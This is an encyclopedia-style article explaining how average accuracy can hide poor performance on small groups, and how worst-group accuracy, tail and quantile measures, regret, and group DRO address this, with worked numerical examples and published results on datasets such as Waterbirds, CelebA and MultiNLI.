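# Worst-group, tail and quantile metrics in machine learning evaluation

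## What an average score reports and what it leaves out

Worst-group, tail and quantile metrics measure how a machine learning model does on the part of its data where it does worst. Researchers report them alongside the average score or instead of it. Some, such as value-at-risk, come from finance, where banks use it to estimate how large a bad loss could be. Others grew out of research on fairness and on models used on a different mix of cases than they were trained on. Like the more familiar average, all of these metrics reduce a list of results, one for each test item, to a number, but they differ in how they do it.

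### The test set, the loss and the average

Developers usually split their labelled data into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces benchmarking to letting model builders do what they like with the training set and ranking the resulting models on the test set.

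Scoring begins with a per-item loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on one test item. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1. If the model predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give mostly practical reasons for using these standard losses: the mathematics is convenient, software for them exists, and earlier work in the field used them.

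The mean of the per-item losses estimates the expected error on unseen data, which MIT's *Classification Fundamentals* calls the risk. Course notes from McGill University describe the held-out test set as another proxy for performance on the underlying data. When each prediction is scored as right or wrong, the mean loss is the error rate, and average accuracy is one minus the error rate.

Models are also normally trained to do well on average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats empirical risk minimisation (ERM) as the standard procedure. ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

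### An average of groups, weighted by size

A group is a subset of the data that shares some stated attribute, such as a region, a label or the background of a photograph. If every item belongs to exactly one group, average accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by the group's share of the test set:

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_K a_K

Here p_k is the share of group k, a_k is the model's accuracy on it, and the shares add up to 1. Most problems with averages follow from this identity. The following invented test set of 1,000 items is the running example.

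| Group | Items | Share | Correct | Accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 873 | 97% | 87.3 |
| B | 80 | 8% | 68 | 85% | 6.8 |
| C | 20 | 2% | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 951 | 95.1% | 95.1 |

Average accuracy across the 1,000 results is 95.1%. For the same results, the macro-average, which counts every group equally, is (97 + 85 + 50) / 3 = 77.3%. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the listed groups, is 50%.

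A group's share of the data limits how much it can affect the average. If the model got every item in group C wrong, the average would drop from 95.1% to 94.1%, and if it got every one right, the average would rise to 96.1%. A group that makes up 1% of the data can lower the average by at most one point. Groups about this small are common in the datasets researchers use to study the problem. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the smallest group in the training data of each dataset it uses, where the data define one. It is 0.9% in CelebA (celebrity photographs), 0.7% in MultiNLI (sentence pairs) and 0.3% in CheXpert (chest X-rays). On a test set with the same proportions as CheXpert, getting that whole group wrong would lower the average by at most 0.3 points.

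The cap also means that a model can have a higher average than another despite doing much worse on a small group. Suppose a second model scores 98% on group A, 85% on B and 10% on C. It gets 882 + 68 + 2 = 952 items right, so its average is 95.2% and it ranks above the first model. It gets nine more items right than the first model in group A, a gain of one percentage point, and eight fewer in group C, a drop of 40 points.

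ERM also weights groups by size, so a group that has little effect on the average score tends to have little effect on training too. For two groups with shares ρ and 1 − ρ and expected losses R₁ and R₂, ERM minimises ρR₁ + (1 − ρ)R₂. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove that, for a fixed family of models, raising ρ can never reduce the difference R₂ − R₁. As the first group's share grows, using the model's capacity to fit the second group does less to lower the total loss. This cannot fully explain weak groups, because Sagawa and colleagues also found them in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

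The macro-average does not share the cap, but it is still an average, with different weights. Some well-known benchmarks use something close to it. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language-understanding tasks, give each task roughly the same weight (Gans, 2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*). Published "average accuracy" can also involve weights that a reader would not guess. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water, but in the test set half do, so that the rare combinations have enough items to measure. Because the plain mean over test items would describe a mix quite unlike the training data, the researchers compute their average by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

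### When the mix in use differs from the mix in the test set

The weights in the identity are the group proportions in the test set. These proportions may differ in deployment, which Yang and colleagues call subpopulation shift. If 60% of real cases come from group A, 20% from B and 20% from C, the model's accuracy is 0.6 × 97 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 85.2%. This is almost ten points below the test score, even though the model's accuracy on each group is the same as before.

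Kim and colleagues give a bound on how far the average can move in this way:

|change in average loss| ≤ d × (highest group loss − lowest group loss)

The distance d is half the sum of the absolute changes in the group shares. In the example, the shares change by 30, 12 and 18 points, so d is 0.30. The group error rates run from 3% to 50%, a range of 47 points, so the bound is 0.30 × 47 = 14.1 points. The actual fall is 9.9 points, because some of the added weight went to group B rather than the worst group. For a given d, a smaller range limits how much the average can change, and if all groups did equally well, changing the mix would not affect it.

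The same arithmetic applies to the scores of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If users pick the hard task three times in four, the agent's pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If they pick the easy task three times in four, it is 0.65. Running the agent more often on the same benchmark tasks makes its score on that benchmark more precise, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

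The mix of cases in a benchmark can differ greatly from the mix in real use. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared what programmers type to coding agents with the problem statements in two popular coding benchmarks. Requests that state the problem and little else made up 88% of the real prompts but 7% of the benchmark problems. The study then rewrote the problem statements of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real prompts and ran seven models on both versions. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and one model moved from fourth place to second. Because the underlying tasks stayed the same, the fall comes from the change in the requests. None of the seven was among the strongest models of the time, which may well have coped better with sparse requests.

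When developers know the mix of domains in actual use, they can correct the average. Gans proposes multiplying each domain's score by its share of use, estimated from usage logs, and adding the results. Weighting all domains equally can mislead. Gans compares a model's abilities to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the long spans stand for the areas where a model is unreliable, counting each area once makes the model look better than its users will find it. In the 1,000-item example, the weak group is small, so the macro-average makes the model look worse than its users will find it.

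### When the average is the right summary

In some settings, the mean is enough. Suppose a company expects a million queries in the same proportions as its test set, and each wrong answer costs it one dollar and costs nobody else anything. At an error rate of 4.9%, it should expect to lose $49,000, and it should prefer whichever model has the higher average score. This reasoning depends on knowing the mix of cases, on every error costing the same, and on losses being ones that can legitimately be added up across the people who suffer them.

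If the mix of groups in use is known but differs from the test set's, reweighting the group scores is enough. If the mix is unknown, worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound on average accuracy for every possible mix of the listed groups, since a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest term. If the relevant groups cannot be listed beforehand, evaluators can instead use worst-case subpopulation performance. This is the highest expected loss over all subpopulations that are defined by chosen attributes and make up at least a given share of the data.

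Errors can differ in severity. One translation may contain a clumsy phrase while another reverses a medical instruction, and in a mean over many documents, a large number of good translations can offset the second error. A graded loss records the difference, and measures that focus on the largest losses preserve it. The quantile, or value-at-risk, is the loss that only a share α of cases exceeds. Conditional value-at-risk is the mean loss over the worst share α. Neither is very informative when every loss is 0 or 1. In the running example, the quantile is 0 at α = 5%, because only 4.9% of items have a loss above 0, and it jumps to 1 at α = 4%.

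An average score also leaves out which kinds of errors a system makes. Suppose a face-matching system is 90% accurate for each of two groups of 100 people, but all ten errors are false matches in one group and missed matches in the other. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), a paper on facial recognition in law enforcement, describes this pattern of equal accuracy with unequal error rates. The difference matters because a false match may lead police to an innocent person, while a missed match does not. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this difference either, since both groups score 90%. Detecting it requires disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group, with false matches and missed matches counted separately.

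The condition about adding up losses is partly a moral one. A company can offset a loss on one customer with a gain on another, but a patient in group C gets no benefit from the model's 97% accuracy on group A. The Carnegie Mellon University notes include the question "Whose costs and benefits?" in their introduction to loss functions. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that researchers who use language models in place of human survey respondents must show validity for each subgroup, because the groups that an aggregate figure misrepresents are often the ones that the resulting decisions affect most. Disaggregated evaluation makes such losses visible. The minimax rule goes further and selects the model whose worst-off group does best. Whether to use that rule is disputed, and measurement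 can't settle the question.

### Three meanings of "tail"

In machine learning evaluation, "tail" can mean the worst losses, the rarest inputs, or rare bad outputs among repeated runs on one input. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

For quantiles and conditional value-at-risk, the tail is the set of highest losses. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the term for facts and inputs that seldom occur, however well the model handles them. The paper recommends splitting test sets by how often an entity appears, by dialect or by demographic attribute, because a single aggregate score hides failures on these rare cases.

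The running example shows how little the two tails may overlap. The model gets 49 items wrong, of which 27 are in group A, 12 in B and 10 in C. The worst 5% of losses therefore come mostly from group A, the largest group, on which the model is 97% accurate. The rarest inputs are the 20 items of group C, and the model gets half of them wrong, so only ten items lie in both tails. An engineer who worked through the worst losses would spend more than half the time on group A, and could easily miss that the error rate in group C is more than sixteen times as high.

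Repeated runs matter because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses "tail" in this sense, to discuss the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed query. At billions of queries a day, even very improbable answers will occur, and a test that runs each item once will seldom catch them.

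Averages over runs lose information in the same way as averages over groups. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a mean pass rate of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. The probability of solving a randomly chosen task three times in a row is 50% for the first agent and 12.5% for the second. Milletarì and Kundu include this measure, written pass^k for k attempts, in their framework because it distinguishes such agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only the single-attempt pass rate, which cannot distinguish the two agents, and too often base it on a single run.

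Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. They have the model choose the most probable next word at every step so that a given prompt always yields the same response and all the variation comes from the prompts. Their estimates changed substantially when they drew the prompts from a different distribution. A tail probability, like an average, therefore describes a model on a stated population of inputs.

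## Worst-group accuracy: definition and the argument for it

For K groups with accuracies a₁ to a_K, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them:

worst-group accuracy = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_K)

The worst-group loss is the largest R_k, where R_k is the model's expected loss on group k. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this equals one minus worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the gold standard in work on subpopulation shift.

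The evaluator has to define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for every combination of an attribute and a label, so "waterbirds on land" is a group in Waterbirds. Other researchers group by an attribute alone, such as language or hospital. Some published figures are averages of several minima. Kim and colleagues, who take their metrics from Tong and colleagues (2025), find the worst of four groups for each attribute and average the results. If the minimum were 50% for one attribute and 80% for another, they would report 65%, even though the model scores 50% on one of the groups.

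### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Suppose that in use a share q_k of cases comes from group k. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. The model's expected loss on this mixture is

L(q) = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + … + q_K R_K

The worst mixture follows in three steps.

1. Let R_max be the largest group loss. Since R_k ≤ R_max and q_k ≥ 0, each term q_kR_k is at most q_kR_max.
2. Adding the terms gives L(q) ≤ (q₁ + … + q_K)R_max = R_max. No mixture has a higher loss than the worst group.
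3. A mixture that consists only of the worst group has a loss of exactly R_max, so the bound is tight.

With three groups, the possible mixtures form a triangle whose corners are the pure groups. The loss is linear in the groups' shares, so its graph over the triangle is a tilted plane, which is highest at a corner. With more groups, the triangle becomes a simplex, and Sagawa and colleagues likewise note that a linear function on it reaches its optimum at a vertex. In the 1,000-item example, the error rates at the corners are 3%, 15% and 50%. An even mix of B and C has an error rate of 32.5%, and no mixture exceeds 50%.

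The derivation requires the overall score to be a weighted average of the group scores, which is not true of every metric. One exception is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, point out that a group's AUC does not measure how the model ranks its members against those of other groups. The AUC for the whole population can therefore be lower than the AUC of the worst group. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.4 to a sick patient and 0.3 to a healthy one in the first group, and 0.9 and 0.8 in the second. The AUC is 1 in both groups, but 0.75 in the pooled data, because the healthy patient at 0.8 ranks above the sick one at 0.4.

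### The argument from an unknown mixture

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue for a worst-mixture objective when many phones or other devices train a shared model without their data leaving the device. Whether a phone takes part can depend on whether it is charging or online, so the training data may not reflect how people use the model. In their example, the data come mainly from expensive phones popular with technical users, while most phones belong to other kinds of users. The same problem arises for cloud services whose customers won't share their data. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also models the true distribution as a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights.

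As an argument for a metric, it has three premises:

1. The evaluator does not know the mix of groups in deployment.
2. Any mix of the listed groups is possible, and nothing but the mix will change.
3. The evaluator wants a figure that average accuracy in deployment cannot fall below.

If these premises hold, worst-group accuracy is the right number to report, because it is the highest accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach under every mix of groups. The premises are open to question.

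Developers usually know something about the mix of groups their model will encounter in deployment. A company with usage logs knows last month's mix and can reweight its group scores to match. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download knows much less, and so does a company about to enter a new country.

**Any mix is possible.** This is the weakest premise. Group C makes up 2% of the example data and may never make up 100% of a deployment. When groups are defined partly by label, a deployment with only one group doesn't need a classifier, because every example has the same label. For instance, a deployment with only waterbirds on land has no landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that too broad a set of test distributions produces models optimised for implausible worst cases. They define their groups from known spurious correlations to avoid this, but their set of mixtures still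 includes those made up entirely of one group.

One reply is to exclude implausible mixtures, which Mohri and colleagues' definition allows by taking the maximum over a chosen subset of mixtures. If the evaluator can justify capping group B at 30% of cases and group C at 10%, the worst remaining mixture is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and the guaranteed accuracy rises from 50% to 88.7%.

Another reply is that some pure mixtures are ordinary. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) evaluates prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages, one of them Amharic. Moderators of an Amharic forum see only comments from the Amharic group. Similarly, when each group is one hospital's patients, each hospital sees only one group. The premise is much easier to accept for groups like these than for combinations of a background and a label.

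The guarantee also assumes that only the mix of groups changes. It fails if the cases within a group become harder, or if a group appears that was not on the list. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, address unlisted groups by treating the observed ones as a sample from a larger population of groups. They prove a worst-case bound that covers unseen groups, provided that groups close to the worst possible case are not too rare. The bound includes an extra error term that shrinks as the number of observed groups grows. One of their applications uses data from hundreds of kidney transplant centres, but the bound would be of little use to an evaluator with three groups.

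People who want a guarantee can use worst-group accuracy as a floor, but it doesn't show how far above that floor a model usually performs. A model that scores 97%, 85% and 50% on three groups has the same worst-group accuracy as one that scores 50% on all three, though hardly anyone would consider them equally good.

The guarantee also covers only accuracy. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. In a hypothetical screening test of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the model flags 10 of them along with 20 healthy people. If the ill and the healthy are the two groups, worst-group accuracy is 50% and precision is 33%. Lowering the threshold so that the model flags 18 of the ill and 98 of the healthy raises worst-group accuracy to 90% but reduces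 precision to 16%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the people the test flags.

### Comparison with other summaries

The best-to-worst gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. The table shows both, along with the averages, for the 1,000-item example and for four invented changes to the model.

| Model | A, B, C (%) | Average (%) | Macro-average (%) | Worst group (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
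|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97, 85, 50 | 95.1 | 77.3 | 50 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Version 1 | 93, 85, 70 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 70 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Version 2 | 97, 100, 40 | 96.1 | 79.0 | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Version 3 | 80, 80, 50 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 50 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Version 4 | 60, 50, 30 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |

Version 1 gets 36 fewer answers right in group A and four more right in group C. Its average falls by more than three points, while its worst-group accuracy rises by 20 points. Version 2 improves both averages because group B gains more than group C loses, but its worst-group accuracy falls. Like the ordinary average, the macro-average lets one group's gain offset another's loss.

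A different weakness of the gap and the ratio is that a model can improve on them by becoming less accurate. Version 3 narrows the gap and raises the ratio without raising any group's accuracy. In version 4 all three groups lose accuracy, yet the gap shrinks from 47 points to 30. The ratio gets slightly worse, so one measure of inequality can improve while the other worsens. Worst-group accuracy does not rise in either version.

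Słowik and Bottou (2021) give an example with a simple linear classifier in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*. Standard training gets 97% of the majority group right and 58% of the minority. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains for the worst group, gets 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts the two groups equally. If the majority made up 90% of cases, average accuracy over all cases would fall from 93.1% to 82.9%.

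Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the labels, so it needs no information about groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items have the label "yes" and the original model gets 170 of them right, along with 781 of the 800 "no" items. Worst-class accuracy is then 85%, since group C is too small to affect either label's accuracy much. If the model got ten more "yes" items from group A right, worst-class accuracy would rise to 90%, but worst-group accuracy would stay at 50%.

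Worst-class accuracy can still be a good way to choose between models when nobody has labelled the groups. Yang and colleagues compared several criteria for deciding when to stop training with a choice made with full knowledge of worst-group test accuracy. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with that choice when training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points lower when it stopped at the highest overall accuracy.

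If groups combine an attribute with a label, worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on how readily the model predicts the positive label. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Marchenko and Somov found that it mostly tracked how often the model predicted "toxic". They prefer to compute balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, for each attribute group and then take the minimum. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs loses 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy but only 3.2 points of worst-group balanced accuracy.

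A change in the worst-group score may also not match the change in any one group's score. In Marchenko and Somov's multilingual test, Amharic started lowest, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, and one prompt raised it by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The 2.4-point estimate is relevant to an evaluator who wants a floor over all languages, while the 6.1-point estimate is relevant to one who wants to know whether the prompt helped Amharic speakers.

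The minimum also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the data. If group C consists of two halves of ten items each, and the model gets seven right in one and three in the other, listing the halves separately lowers worst-group accuracy from 50% to 30% without any change to the model. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) models group accuracies as independent random draws and finds that the expected minimum falls as the number of groups rises. Worst-group scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are therefore hard to compare. The paper suggests a measure based on several of the worst groups instead of one.

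### Groups that are hard for every model

A group can have the lowest accuracy because training gave it too little weight or because its cases are difficult for any model. Słowik and Bottou give the example of data collected with bad cameras. If the loss on those images is always the highest, training for the worst group amounts to training for them alone, and small gains there can make the model much worse on the other groups.

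The choice of loss can create the same problem. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on medical records to predict which patients would die in hospital. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that simply predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have an expected loss of about 0.04 for patients aged 30 to 44, of whom 0.6% died, and about 0.17 for those aged 75 to 89, of whom 4.1% died. The older group would look worse even if the model were equally informative about both. AUC ordered the groups differently. Patients aged 18 to 29 had one of the lowest death rates, but their AUC of 0.73 was as low as that of the oldest group.

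Worst-group regret tries to separate difficulty from neglect by subtracting the best achievable loss for each group:

regret of model f on group k = R_k(f) − lowest R_k that any available model achieves

Worst-group regret is the largest of these differences. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that using it can reverse a ranking. In the paper's example, every value in group 1 is 0.1, while the values in group 2 are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both groups, and the loss is the squared error.

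| | Guess 0.3 | Guess 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on group 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss on group 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| **Worst-group loss** | 0.29 | **0.26** |
| Regret on group 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret on group 2 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **Worst-group regret** | **0.03** | 0.21 |

Minimising worst-group loss selects 0.6, because group 2 has the higher loss under either guess. But 0.25 of group 2's loss is noise that no guess could remove. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers group 2's loss by only 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. Minimising regret selects 0.3, which is also closer overall to the two groups' true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

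Mohri and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that training on pooled data can give a poor worst case. One group always has label 1, and the other group's labels are coin flips. The pooled model assigns label 1 a probability of 3/4, for a worst-group cross-entropy of 0.84. The worst-case model assigns it 1/2, which lowers worst-group cross-entropy to 0.69, the lowest possible for a coin flip, but treats the perfectly predictable group as a coin flip too. The pooled model is better on worst-group regret, at 0.29 against 0.69 for the worst-case model.

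Mo and colleagues work out when one group alone determines the linear regression model that minimises worst-group loss. Suppose two groups have noise variances of 10 and 1, and using either group's best model on the other adds 4 to the loss. Minimising worst-group loss selects the first group's best model, with losses of 10 and 5. If the groups' inputs have the same covariance, minimising worst-group regret selects the model halfway between the two groups' best models, with losses of 11 and 2, each 1 above the lowest that group can achieve.

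Regret can also lead to the worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, and the small quantity they leave unspecified is set to 0.01 here. Model X has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, Y has 0.5 and 0.9, and Z has 0.51 and 0.4. Z looks like the sensible choice because it is far better than Y on group 2 and barely worse on group 1. Worst-group loss selects Z, but worst-group regret selects Y, at 0.50 against 0.51 for Z, because X sets an unrealistically high standard for group 1. Without X, regret would also select Z, so the ranking of two serious candidates can depend on a third model that nobody would deploy.

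The larger practical difficulty is that nobody observes the best achievable loss. Słowik and Bottou suggest estimating it by building the best possible model for each group separately, using data from other groups if that helps. If a shared model later beats the estimate, which is a real possibility for small groups, the estimate has to be revised. Pfohl and colleagues found that training a separate model for each patient group generally did no better than training one model on all patients. If the estimated loss is too high, regret looks smaller than it is.

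When groups are defined partly by the label, subtracting the best achievable error changes nothing. A model that always answers "waterbird" makes no errors on waterbirds over land, so if such a model is available, the best achievable error is zero and regret equals the ordinary error rate. Regret adds information only for groups that contain more than one label, such as those defined by language, hospital or age band.

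The best achievable loss also depends on the data and the type of model. If cheap cameras blur a group's photographs, that group's best achievable loss rises. Regret is measured relative to that loss, so a model can have zero regret and still fail the people in the pictures. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to decide whether each group's best achievable performance is acceptable before they train for the worst group. If it isn't, developers should find out why, and they may need to collect better data.

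## Evidence that high averages hide failing groups

A neural network can score above 90% on average and still get most of the cases in a small group wrong. In studies of photographs, text and medical data, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy ranges from under two percentage points to more than 80, depending on the data and the training method. The usual starting point is the 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues, which used three datasets where some attribute predicts the label for most but not all training items.

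### Three datasets with a shortcut

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

The other two datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI, contain correlations that nobody introduced deliberately. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation words such as "never" or "nothing" in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain a negation word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. The researchers had to make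 their own MultiNLI test set because the official one was accessible only through online leaderboards, which did not let them compute accuracy by group.

They then fine-tuned standard pretrained networks with ERM, using ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text.

| Dataset | Smallest group's share of training data | Average test accuracy (%) | Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
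| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 97.3 | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.8 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 82.5 | 65.7 | 16.8 |

On CelebA, which has only two labels, the model did worse on its worst group than random guessing would. If the worst group was also the smallest, its errors lowered the average by about half a point on Waterbirds and CelebA, and by about a quarter of a point on MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds average would be much lower without the weighting by training-set shares. About 23% of the training birds are waterbirds. If the same is true of the test set, waterbirds on land make up nearly 12% of it, since half of the test waterbirds appear over land. A 40% error rate in that group would then take almost five points off an unweighted mean, compared with half a point off the weighted one.

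### Why training for the worst group did not help at first

Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% for all three datasets. The networks had fitted the training examples from the small groups but learned little from them that carried over to new examples.

When ERM brings the loss on every training item close to zero, the loss for every group is close to zero too, including the worst one. The model is then already almost optimal for group DRO, which has little room to reduce the worst-group training loss further. With default settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1% and raised it on MultiNLI only from 65.7% to 66.4%. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%.

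The researchers remedied this by preventing the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. They tried penalizing large weights a thousand or more times more strongly than usual and, separately, ending training early. A network that can't fit all its training data has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others, so the choice of objective then matters.

| Dataset and setting | ERM average (%) | ERM worst group (%) | Group DRO average (%) | Group DRO worst group (%) |
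|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, the same restrictions that helped group DRO made ERM worse for the weakest group. In the most extreme case, the early-stopped Waterbirds models, the averages differ by only 0.6 points. Anyone comparing only the averages would pick the ERM model, which gets about 93% of its worst group wrong. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

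Models still generalised less well on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training for the smallest group, and 1.0 point less accurate for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

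Group DRO needs a group label for every training item, but it can still improve worst-group accuracy when the labels are somewhat wrong. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

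### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Three datasets chosen for their shortcuts can't show how common the problem is or how often the remedies work. Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 settings, picked the one that performed best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds.

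They distinguished four ways in which training data can differ from test data, and a dataset can have several at once. To find out which part of a network the remedies affect, they split each network into the final layer, which turns features into a label, and the rest, which computes the features. They then balanced the training data for one part at a time. The last two columns give the average gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

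| Kind of shift | What is different in the training data | Balancing the final layer | Balancing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label, but not in the test data | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are missing altogether | −0.4 | −0.4 |

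For spurious correlations and class imbalance, models trained with ERM seem to learn the necessary features but weight them badly in the final layer, which takes little compute to retrain. Balancing can't add an attribute value that is missing from the training data.

Without attribute labels, empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9% over the 12 datasets. The best algorithm, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the final layer on balanced data, averaged 66.2%. All of that gain came from the chest X-ray datasets CheXpert and CXRMultisite, along with Waterbirds and CelebA. On the other eight datasets combined, DFR did slightly worse than ERM. Several other algorithms averaged lower than ERM over all 12.

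One of the eight is CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset. It is also part of WILDS, a benchmark published by Koh and colleagues in 2021 that includes satellite images. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% on CivilComments. The best algorithm, which simply reweights the two classes, reached 68.6%, and one method designed for imbalanced classes reached only 28.4%.

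Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that balancing the data can compete with more elaborate methods. The results of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this when attribute labels are unavailable and methods that need groups treat each class as a group. In that setting, sampling equally from each class gave an average worst-group accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 64.5% for group DRO. On CheXpert, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3% without using the patients' attributes. Most of ERM's failure on CheXpert therefore seems to come from label imbalance rather than from neglect of a particular kind of patient.

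Balancing did less well when Sagawa and colleagues had full group labels and sampled equally from each group. On Waterbirds it reached 88.0%, close to group DRO's 91.4%, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling accounts for how small a group is but not for how hard it is to fit, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight during training for as long as its loss stays high.

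The way researchers choose among trained models can matter as much as the algorithm. The previous section gave the average drop in worst-group accuracy from stopping training at the highest overall accuracy, but the drop varies greatly between datasets. On CheXpert, Yang and colleagues found that this rule lost 30.9 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost 0.4. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the two rules lost 1.9 and 1.5 points. Relying on average accuracy can therefore lead developers to keep a worse model before they report any results.

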